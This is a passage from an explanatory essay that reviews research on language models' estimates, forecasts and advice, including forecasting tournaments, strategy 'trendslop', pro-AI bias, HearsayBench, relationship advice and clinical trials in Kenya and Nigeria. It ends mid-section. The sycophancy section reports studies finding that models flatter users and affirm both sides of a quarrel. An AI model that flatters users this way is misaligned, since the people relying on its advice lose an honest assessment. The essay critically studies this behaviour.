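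Given only a country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 percentage points on average, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 8.1, GPT-4o mini by 9.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13. When the researchers also supplied the share of people in the country who had said they would give, the average error of Claude and Llama fell to 5.4 points. GPT-4o mini and Gemini relied too heavily on the new number, and their errors rose to 14 and 15 points.

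When given all the available information about each country, Claude had an average error of 4.6 points, about the same as that of an ordinary regression (4.8), although the regression was first fitted to the correct answers for most of the countries. The models may have recalled some answers, because the survey dates from 2021–22 and its results could have been in their training text. To check, the researchers swapped the countries' names and kept the other data the same. The errors barely changed, so the models were mostly using the data provided. This test can't rule out recall when the models were given only a country's name.

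Text may be an unusually good source for this kind of question, because people form their ideas about strangers' opinions partly from news and social media, and models learn from the same material. If that material makes the public look less generous than it is, models could pick up the same mistaken belief that people hold, which is the correct answer here. All four models were less accurate for poorer countries and for countries where fewer people use the internet, as one would expect if those countries supply less of the text.

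### Picking Kickstarter projects

When models predict the future, they cannot have already read the answer. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models on 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. Each model saw every possible pair of projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers turned each model's 870 comparisons into a ranking. They gave the same information to 346 managers and three investors with MBAs.

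Each ranking's score was its rank correlation with the money the projects eventually raised, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 0.74, and several other models exceeded 0.60. The human evaluators scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Gemini ordered about 79 per cent of the pairs of projects correctly, and the best human about 60 per cent. Averaging many rankings, or combining people with models, did no better than the best model alone.

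With only 30 projects, a rank correlation of 0.74 could reflect a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9, by the usual approximation. Picking the best of many models also slightly overstates its accuracy. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain such a large lead over people.

The choice of outcome to predict may matter more. Kickstarter backers are strangers who decide largely from a written pitch, so the money raised depends on how the pitch strikes its readers. Language models have learned from an enormous number of pitches and reactions to them. They would probably have less of an advantage in predicting whether the product will work or whether the company will still exist in three years, because those outcomes depend less on how the pitch reads.

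### Forecasting against experts

Forecasting tournaments cover a wider range of outcomes, such as elections, wars and share prices. Most score probabilities with some version of the Brier score, which for a single question is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Tournaments use questions that are still open, because answers can leak into tests on old ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusts several earlier claims that models had beaten the best human forecasters for this reason.

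The best-known benchmark is ForecastBench, owned by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments. Half of the overall score comes from questions that a program generates from databases, for example on share prices or armed conflicts. The other half comes from questions on prediction markets and similar sites, where people bet on or estimate the outcome. At least 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on an early ranking that uses only the database questions.

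The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce a final figure. The result therefore applies to models with current information and a good procedure, and is weaker evidence of what a model knows from training alone.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the announcement. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with a human score from that year. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives the same caveat and planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term.

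Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters see the current market price when they answer the market questions, so anyone can get a respectable score by copying it. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August 2026, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it by more than luck could explain. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. A model that matches superforecasters on these questions may therefore be only about as good as the market price, which both could see.

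Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the frozen baseline by having professional forecasters compete in each tournament. The table, from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), shows the professionals' average lead over a team of bots, in points per question.

| Tournament | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
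| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The lead in the latest tournament is far too small to distinguish from chance, and four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. The bots also vary widely. The team in the summer result included only the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Forecasters have changed their opinions accordingly. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew his judgement from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now works with an AI forecasting company, but he pointed to bots in five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised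 systems.

These results apply only partly to personal advice. A tournament question defines exactly what counts as a yes, and it usually concerns something journalists are covering, unlike the footfall on Mill Street. People who want advice also tend to ask conditional questions, about what will happen if they sign the lease or take the job. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the things AI systems have yet to prove they can do. They are hard to test because if the woman decides not to sign, nobody finds out whether the forecast about her restaurant was right.

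### Better at order than at amount

Models have ranked things more accurately than they have estimated their sizes. The Kickstarter test scored only the order of the projects. The models that underrated press freedom still gave freer countries higher ratings. As in the survey, the simulated patients on low incomes had more symptoms than those on high incomes, although both groups had too many. But small differences, such as the one between Black and white adults, could disappear.

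Models are more accurate on subjects that people discuss constantly than on specialised health statistics, and more accurate about rich countries than poor ones. They do best on public events, at least when a system can search the news and its developers can see how its earlier forecasts turned out. A model's stated confidence is usually the least reliable number it gives.

So the woman with 60,000 in savings would do better to ask the model which of two empty premises looks more promising than to ask for her chance of lasting two years. If she needs a figure for that chance, the council's records would be a better source. Asking five nearby restaurant owners about their weekly takings could tell her about as much as the model's estimate.

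## Advice tested on written cases

Even if a model correctly ranks one of two vacant premises above the other, the woman with 60,000 in savings still has to decide whether to sign a lease. Recommendations are harder to score than estimates because the right answer is seldom recorded. Researchers mostly test recommendations with written cases, in which they give a model a description of a real or invented situation and judge its advice.

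### Seven choices for a company

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two strategies for a company. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, puts the number of trials at 15,000. The models faced seven choices:

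1. Offer something distinctive (differentiation) or sell a standard product cheaply (commoditisation).
2. Use technology to help workers (augmentation) or to replace them (automation).
3. Plan for the long term or the short term.
4. Look for new kinds of business (exploration) or get more out of the existing one (exploitation).
5. Compete with other firms or collaborate with them.
6. Centralise decisions or decentralise them.
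7. Change radically or in small steps.

The models nearly always chose differentiation, augmentation and the long term. *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study, reports that they differed notably only on the fourth choice, where ChatGPT tended to choose exploration. The researchers varied the company, for instance from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the wording of the question, but neither had much effect. They had expected advice based on a company's circumstances to change with the company. A lunch counter beside an office block might do best with three cheap dishes and a fast queue, but a model that always recommends differentiation will suggest a distinctive menu.

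The study didn't measure how any firm fared after taking the advice, whereas the Kickstarter tournament compared each ranking with the money raised. If differentiation suits four firms in five, a model that always recommends it will be right 80 per cent of the time. To show that uniform advice is bad, researchers need cases where they know the unfashionable option is better. The preference for the long term comes closest to being shown to be wrong, because a company that will soon run out of cash cannot carry out a five-year plan.

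Forcing a choice also rules out sensible mixtures, such as automating invoices while giving sales staff better tools, which plenty of firms do. The models often combined strategies when they were free to, but Romasanta and colleagues count this against them too, on the grounds that a firm pursuing everything has no priorities. A model could therefore do well only by picking one strategy and switching to the other when the company changed.

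The labels may have influenced the answers as well. Hardly anyone uses "commoditisation" as a compliment, and a manager who pursues it will probably talk about low prices. Repeating the test with "sell a standard product for less than anyone else" would show whether the models rejected the option because of the strategy or just the word. The order of the options matters too. Columbia Business School reports a study by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia in which models strongly favoured whichever option came first. Researchers have to present each pair in both orders to tell a preference for the long term from a preference for the first option.

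Romasanta and colleagues attribute the tendency to the training text, in which words like "augmentation" and "collaboration" have pleasant associations. That is plausible, but the people who rated answers during post-training may have liked the same words, and we can't tell from the answers alone where the tendency came from.

### Does a model repeat the commonest idea?

In *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, McBride (2026) gives a general reason to expect fashionable advice. Training has the strongest effect on the patterns that recur most often, so common ideas dominate a model's predictions. When the model generates a reply, software usually picks each token from only the most probable candidates. Both steps make unusual ideas less likely to appear. McBride argues that the reply is therefore the "center of gravity" of what people have written about whatever the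 prompt mentions.

This matters for strategy because a plan can lose its value when everyone adopts it. McBride quotes a standard definition of competitive advantage, which requires a strategy that no competitor is using at the same time. If every restaurant owner on Mill Street asks the same assistant how to stand out, they may all get the same advice and end up serving small plates of local produce. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites two recent benchmarks in which models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to respond to competitors and find a distinctive position. Models may therefore advise a business to be different but give it little help in deciding how.

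The inference from common words to common ideas is weaker. "Open a restaurant with no menu" is an unusual plan made of ordinary words, each quite likely to follow the one before. A different prompt changes which ideas are common, so a user can ask for the best case for low prices and get it. The largest models in the colour tests also did much better than word counts.

McBride also concluded that language models could not make scientific breakthroughs, but the mathematical results of 2026 have disproved this. McBride's argument is more convincing for business strategy, where developers cannot train models with checkable rewards as they can in mathematics.

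### Models that recommend AI

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that models often recommend AI, a fashionable choice that could be partly checked against records. They asked 11 models for the five best investments, subjects to study, careers or start-up ideas, using 20 questions in five wordings each. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists and usually came first when it did. It was in nearly every list of subjects and start-ups, 61 per cent of the career lists and 41 per cent of the investment lists.

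These lists don't prove a bias, because AI may have been a good choice. The questions also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options at present, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite another study that found such wording makes models recommend AI more often. So they then asked for figures.

To test pay estimates, the researchers used US government records of 1,002 jobs with AI-related titles and 1,002 others, matched by occupation, state, industry, year and level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0 per cent for the AI jobs and 3.5 per cent for the rest. The researchers then swapped the job titles within 495 of the pairs and changed nothing else. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2 per cent on average, although the records show that the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7 per cent more.

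However, the official figure is a "prevailing wage", a standard rate for an occupation in an area, and employers can pay more. If they pay AI specialists well above that rate, the models' estimates may be closer to real salaries than they appear in the comparison.

The researchers' other test avoids this problem because colleges count the qualifications they award. It used 608 yearly records, half from AI programmes and half from similar computing programmes, such as cybersecurity. Relative to the actual counts, the models' estimates were about 28 per cent higher for the AI programmes. A model that correctly estimated 100 graduates for a computing programme would estimate about 128 for an AI programme of the same size. Among programmes with a record for the year before, the difference fell to about 15 per cent. All 11 models favoured AI in both tests. However, the researchers had switched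 off longer reasoning or kept it to a minimum, and allowing more might have changed the estimates.

The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that models favoured existing policies over new ones in a study of climate-related advice. Researchers put each of more than 7,500 questions to at least six models. The models recommended going ahead with a policy 70 per cent of the time if it was already in place and 34 per cent of the time if it was new. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) adds that advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias.

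Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, since change costs money and somebody presumably had a reason for adopting the policy. The training text might explain both the preference for novelty and the preference for the status quo, if business writers praise new ideas while most other writers take current arrangements for granted. But because this explanation fits either preference equally well, it needs separate evidence, such as counts from the text.

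### What people leave out of their questions

Advice can also go wrong because the user doesn't mention a crucial fact. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 invented messages from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious advice. The circumstances come from reports by United Nations agencies and the campaign group Human Rights Watch. The messages are all in English and cover more than 80 regions. In one, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning. She doesn't mention that she lives in Afghanistan, which bars girls over 12 from secondary school.

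Another message comes from a doctoral student in the United States whose father has died. She mentions a travel ban and writes that she must choose between saying goodbye and finishing her PhD on her single-entry visa. The reader must infer that if she flies home for the burial, she won't be able to come back. Iranmanesh and colleagues warn that a model may tell her to contact the international student office or apply for an emergency visa, as if the ban left those routes open. The reply they show acknowledged how serious her situation was but suggested legal routes without any basis for them. Contacting the office would probably do her little harm, but she would be in real trouble if she booked a flight expecting an emergency visa to get her back.

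The researchers explain such omissions with Grice's account of conversation. Someone who has lived under a restriction for years treats it as background and asks only about the current problem. People leave the obvious out of both what they publish and what they ask, so the same habit contributes to both gaps. Clues often remain, such as an elaborate workaround for a simple problem, which suggests that the simple solution is unavailable.

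Iranmanesh and colleagues first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 draft the messages. The drafts named the restriction outright, hid it too well for anyone to find, or described it as a foreigner would. In one draft, the student asks about a "humanitarian visa". So the researchers wrote the messages themselves.

They then recruited 57 people from 37 countries to check a random half of the messages, each reading only messages from their own region. The checkers said who they thought was writing and what constrained that person before seeing the intended background. They identified the situation correctly in 189 of 200 cases. Most checkers came through university networks, mainly groups for international students. A student from Pakistan may well recognise a message from a child in debt bondage at a brick kiln, but is less likely to know how that child would phrase it.

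Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the replies from 1 to 5. It judged how safe the advice was and whether each reply showed an understanding of the situation, gave advice the person could follow, had a fitting tone, and was honest about what was unknown. The table shows seven of the 15 models.

| Model | Understanding | Feasibility | Tone | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 4.76 | 3.08 |
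| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.09 | 3.60 | 4.07 | 2.85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.87 | 2.92 | 3.87 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.38 | 1.57 | 2.13 | 1.95 |

All 15 models scored lower on feasibility than on understanding, by 24 per cent on average and by 5 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. No model averaged above 3.1 for safety.

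The 24 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the two scores follow different rules. A reply has to respect at least two of the person's constraints to get a 3 for feasibility, for example, and stricter marking could explain part of the gap. Comparing models on the same score is more reliable. OpenAI's newer model did far better than its older one on feasibility (4.17 against 2.75) but only somewhat better on safety (3.08 against 2.59). Most of the safety gain came from avoiding physical dangers such as arrest or violence. The newer model improved much less at avoiding advice that could get someone punished by their family, employer or community.

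The judge is one of the tested models, and it ranked itself fourth overall. Its scores on a sample of replies agreed well with those of people from the regions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That figure may somewhat overstate the agreement, because the researchers had revised the scoring rules until agreement was high. GPT-5.5 rescored some replies as a second judge, and 90 per cent of its scores were within one point of the first judge's, which is a loose standard on a five-point scale.

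Some of the failures are clear without a judge's assessment. One message comes from a woman in Bangladesh whose husband rapes her. Six models referred her to the same legal aid organisation, but each gave a different phone number, and none matched a number the organisation lists. In another case, an undocumented Afghan girl whom traffickers force to beg in Tehran asks how to send money home. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked whether she was in France, because she had mentioned the metro. GPT-5.5 suggested telling the transit police, who would be more likely to detain her than to protect her.

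A live search could correct the phone numbers. The police advice is a different kind of mistake, because it is standard and would be right for most people who ask. A model needs to recognize that this girl is an exception, or ask her a question before answering. The test scored only the reply to a single message, so a model that asked a good question never got her answer.

### Hearing one side of a quarrel

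People who describe a conflict choose which facts to include, and they are seldom neutral. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) describes a man who posted on r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum. He had saved for eight years while living with his parents. His girlfriend rented and earned less, and he resented that he would pay most of the cost of a house. The most popular reply called him selfish and told him to break up with her because she deserved someone better. A language model thanked him for sharing his feelings and offered to help him talk to her. Neither the commenters nor the model had heard from the girlfriend.

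Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or flatter its users. Van Nuenen cites Cheng and colleagues, who used a benchmark called ELEPHANT and found that models tend to protect users' good opinion of themselves and to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. Two people on opposite sides of a quarrel could therefore each get an assistant's support.

The model isn't always wrong to give the two of them opposite verdicts, because they may have given it different facts. He might mention her debts, for example, while she mentions that he never asked her about the house. To isolate sycophancy, researchers could keep the facts the same and change only which of the two is asking, much as Trabelsi and colleagues changed only the job title.

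Van Nuenen compared four cheap models with Reddit commenters on 11,565 posts from the forum. He gave each model the text of a post with no added instructions and compared its reply with the highest-scoring substantial comment. He measured how strongly a reply favoured leaving by counting words such as "leave" and "divorce" as a share of those words plus words such as "communicate" and "forgive". He looked separately at 153 posts where at least 70 per cent of comments leaned towards leaving. Many of these posts were about controlling behaviour or infidelity.

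| | All posts | Posts where most comments favoured leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flag" about as often as the commenters did, but they were much less likely to tell anyone to leave. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to start planning her exit, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

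From the first column to the second, the models' scores for directive advice rose by 40 to 70 per cent and the commenters' by 50 per cent. The models therefore did respond to clearer cases, though from a lower starting point. This is evidence against van Nuenen's conclusion that the models apply a fixed ceiling to directive advice however clear the case is. He also chose the 153 posts by looking for directive language in the comments, which was bound to raise the commenters' score.

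More importantly, Reddit's votes are a poor guide to good advice. Readers reward certainty, so a comment like "it depends what he'd say" is unlikely to reach the top. The voters don't know what the poster left out, whether she has anywhere to go, or what happened afterwards. Van Nuenen acknowledges this and treats the forum as an extreme point of comparison. The models' advice may have been too cautious in the case of the husband with the stopwatch and about right for many other posts.

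### Corpus, post-training or missing facts

Experiments like these can show that advice leans in some direction more easily than they can show why. Swapping the job titles showed that the title alone changes a model's salary estimate. The model could have learned this from enthusiastic articles about AI or from raters who liked ambitious answers. Trabelsi and colleagues mention both explanations, along with the instructions that tell a model it is an AI assistant, but their design can't separate the three.

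A better clue comes from Van Nuenen's study, in which he asked the models to answer 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would. This closed about half of the gap between the models and the commenters in hedging, and 38 per cent of the gap in recommendations to leave. The models had evidently learned the blunter style from text but did not use it by default, which suggests that post-training made their advice milder. But all the text people have written about relationships, including that of counsellors and magazine columnists, may also be milder on average than Reddit. And the instruction put the models even further behind the commenters in telling people that they were allowed to act.

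A more direct test would give the same cases to a base model and to the assistant built from it. Both share a pretraining corpus, so any difference in their advice would have to come from post-training. Base models are awkward to question, but researchers could try this with an openly documented model such as Olmo 3.

Missing facts are the easiest cause to test, because a researcher can supply them. If the student's message also said that the ban allows no emergency visas, and a model still recommended one, a missing fact could not explain the mistake. HearsayBench's scoring partly separates missing facts from other causes. The judge scores feasibility against constraints it can find in the message, but scores safety against the full background, which the model never saw. A low safety score can therefore mean that the model reasoned badly or that the message left out what it needed to know.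 In the quarrel about the house, changing the corpus or post-training would not supply the girlfriend's version.

### The case is a description too

A written case can't fully test how a model copes with an incomplete description, because the case is itself an incomplete description. The "full background" of the student's message is a short text that the researchers wrote from published reports, so the marking can't account for anything those reports left out. In the strategy study, the description of a company might include little more than whether it was a start-up or a conglomerate, and none of the local knowledge that Hayek thought decisive.

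Written cases also tend to include the facts that matter and little else, whereas real users often describe irrelevant details at length and omit important facts, such as the rent when they ask about a flat. Users also misread replies, argue with them, or follow only the parts they like, and researchers can observe this only in trials with users. The Reddit posts come from people with real problems, but those people were writing for strangers and may have described their problems differently from how they would to an assistant.

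The marking is also limited by what the case writer knows. If whoever wrote a case about the premises on Mill Street doesn't know that the bus stop will move in the spring, a reply that never mentions buses can get full marks.

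## What happened when people used the advice

In a trial, real people decide what to tell the model and which parts of its answer to follow, whereas in a written case the researcher chooses the facts and nobody acts on the reply. Researchers running a trial can sometimes also measure whether the participants end up healthier or earn more.

Most conversations with assistants don't involve that kind of decision. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sorted 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About 40 per cent were about software development, and a smaller share were about relationships, health and society combined. Claude is popular with programmers, so other assistants probably get more personal questions. Even a small share can mean many people. Sharma and colleagues cite over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT,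 and if one in a hundred asked it about a personal decision each week, that would be over eight million people.

### Ten medical scenarios

Researchers at the University of Oxford recruited 1,298 people in Great Britain and asked them to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the ten scenarios included a sudden severe headache and chest pain during pregnancy. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, or any source they liked. They also tested the models alone on the same scenarios. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

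| | Models alone (% correct) | People using the models (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a relevant condition | 94.9 | Under 34.5 |
| Choosing the right next step | 56.3 | Under 44.2 |

People who used a model did no better on either question than people who used their own sources.

The models had the medical knowledge to name the conditions, so most of the 60-point gap in the first row must come from the exchange between model and person. In the second row, the models chose the wrong next step nearly 44 per cent of the time on their own, and involving a person lowered the score by only about another 12 points. The models' own choices were therefore a large part of the problem in the second row, and for someone in pain, deciding whether to call an ambulance matters more than naming the illness.

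According to a University of Oxford summary, people often didn't know what information to give the models, and small differences in how they asked led to very different answers. The models also tended to mix good and bad information, and people struggled to tell which was which.

Suppose someone tells a model that they have a terrible headache and want to lie down. They don't mention that it came on within seconds, because they don't know that a sudden start can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. The model suggests a migraine, dehydration or, less probably, something serious, and the person picks the migraine. The invented messages in HearsayBench leave out restrictions that the sender would take for granted, whereas this person leaves out a fact because only someone with medical training would know it mattered.

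Tests without human users, including tests in which software played the patient, failed to predict these problems. A model that plays a patient probably reports the symptoms in full, tidy sentences, as the writer of a case would. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, argued in a University of Oxford (2026) press release that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

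The participants had no symptoms, though. A person with a real headache has more at stake and can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether their neck feels stiff. Newer models may do better, but greater medical knowledge could add at most about five points to a score of 94.9 per cent. To help people name the condition, a model would have to get the relevant facts from them and give an answer they can use.

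### A business adviser on WhatsApp

Business owners who ask an AI for advice have to describe their business in their own words, and their financial accounts later show how the business did. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, half of whom were given a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp. The researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, adds that the trial ran from May to November 2023 with businesses that included food sellers, farms and car washes, and that 80 per cent of the owners had never used ChatGPT or anything similar.

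The final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no clear effect on average revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have done over 15 per cent better. If the two groups were the same size, these effects would average to a gain of about 2.5 per cent, which a trial of 640 varied businesses could easily miss.

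The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the researchers attribute the difference to which suggestions the owners put into practice. An invented example shows how that could happen. Two car-wash owners ask how to earn more, and the adviser tells both to cut prices, advertise, and buy a water tank for days when the mains supply fails. Each owner charges 300 shillings for a wash that costs 200 to provide. One owner cuts the price by 10 per cent, so the profit on each wash drops from 100 shillings to 70, and the business needs 43 per cent more customers to make the same total profit. The other owner knows that the mains fail every Tuesday and buys the tank, so the business can keep washing cars on those days.

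The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the effects differed. The researchers randomised access to the adviser, but the owners chose which advice to follow. Owners of stronger businesses may also have had more money to carry out a good suggestion properly. If the researchers split the owners evenly, each comparison includes only about 160 businesses with the adviser and 160 without.

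A person therefore needs local knowledge, in Hayek's sense, both to describe the situation and to choose from a list of reasonable suggestions. The standard advice that models tend to give may do little harm to a business owner who can see which parts don't apply.

### An AI that checks clinicians' notes

Trained staff should be better than the public at knowing which facts matter. At Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during the visit. When a clinician finished a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, software sent the model the notes so far and a summary of clinical guidelines. The reply appeared as a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians made all the decisions themselves and could ignore a yellow signal,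 but they had to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, the tool ran but hid its alerts, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from.

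| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors (%) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Medical history and examination | 32 | 11 |
| Tests | 10 | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16 | 18 |
| Treatment | 13 | 14 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits is a fall of about 7 percentage points. If that is a 13 per cent reduction in treatment errors, the doctors must have found a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and 49 per cent with it. But when two doctors rated the same visit, they often disagreed on whether the treatment contained an error. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.22, not far above chance.

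The tool worked much better once Penda got clinicians to use it. In the first weeks, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, adjusted the prompts, coached staff and told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share of these visits fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the rest. The estimated reduction in treatment errors rose from 4 to 13 per cent, although the model was the same.

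But the doctors on the panel saw only the records. The largest improvement was in medical histories, and the tool prompted clinicians to fill gaps in their notes. A clinician who had always asked about previous illnesses but had only now started typing the answers would be rated higher without treating anyone differently. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be chance, and about 60 per cent of patients didn't respond. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis, and several of the other researchers worked for Penda.

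### Doctors who examined the same patients

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, compared health workers' notes with the patients they described. Community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments, and wrote a revised plan. A doctor then independently examined and treated the patient, and afterwards rated both plans without knowing which was which. In the early weeks, a software error always put the original plan first, so the researchers used only the ratings for the last 491 patients.

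The health workers changed their diagnoses for 41 per cent of patients and their prescriptions for 54 per cent, and the great majority said the comments were helpful. University doctors who read some of the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

Laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The model's comments led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order more anaemia and urinary infection tests that came back negative. The comments did not significantly increase the number of cases detected.

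The model made an average of 3.75 suggestions per patient. Its suggestions about tests and prescriptions moved the plan away from the doctor's about as often as towards it. Health workers followed roughly a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that matched the doctor's plan. Leaving the final decision to a human, which companies often describe as a safeguard, did little to prevent bad advice from being followed in Kano, perhaps because the people who most needed the advice were also the least able to judge it.

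The researchers also tested how much missing information contributed to the gap between the health worker's plan and the doctor's. They gave the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded instead of those in the health worker's note. Its suggestions improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap.

A doctor's plan can be wrong, though, and good doctors often treat the same patient differently. The cases were also difficult, since the health workers said they would normally refer 77 per cent of the patients to a doctor. The laboratory results don't depend on a doctor's plan, but they cover only three conditions.

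### Did the patients get better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that measured health directly. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the group without it.

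Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, describes this result as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could not tell from this that failures were slightly more common in the AI group, because the 23 per cent refers to the odds of failure after adjusting for clinic and clinician. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. In Kawangware, for example, clinicians with the tool saw 329 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 24, while in Pipeline they saw 90 and 585. If failures were more common in clinics where the AI group saw more patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Even after the adjustment, the result was compatible with anything from 45 per cent lower odds of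 failure to 8 per cent higher.

Failures were too rare for a trial of this size to detect a meaningful difference. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that doing so would take about 139,000 people.

As in the earlier study, the tool improved the notes. The odds that a panel of Kenyan doctors would consider a diagnosis or a treatment plan appropriate were about 70 per cent higher with the tool. But the researchers found no clear difference in how well clinicians prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs or diagnosed high blood pressure and malnutrition. Clinicians with the tool classed 50 per cent of patients as at risk of diabetes, compared with 54 per cent for those without it.

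The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, so bad advice from the model doesn't explain the weak results. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases and partly in another 57 per cent. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified just 28 per cent of the time. Clinicians were with the patient and may sometimes have had a good reason they didn't record, but probably not often enough to explain such a low figure.

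Michigan Public also reports a case in which the tool seems to have worked as intended. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, was seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose, and thought he had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert recommending that she check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The model couldn't examine the boy's heart, but its alert prompted Njeri to do so. People remember cases like this and tell journalists about them, so this one is weak evidence of how often the tool helps. Njeri finds its recommendations useful about half the time.

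### Users who hand over the decision

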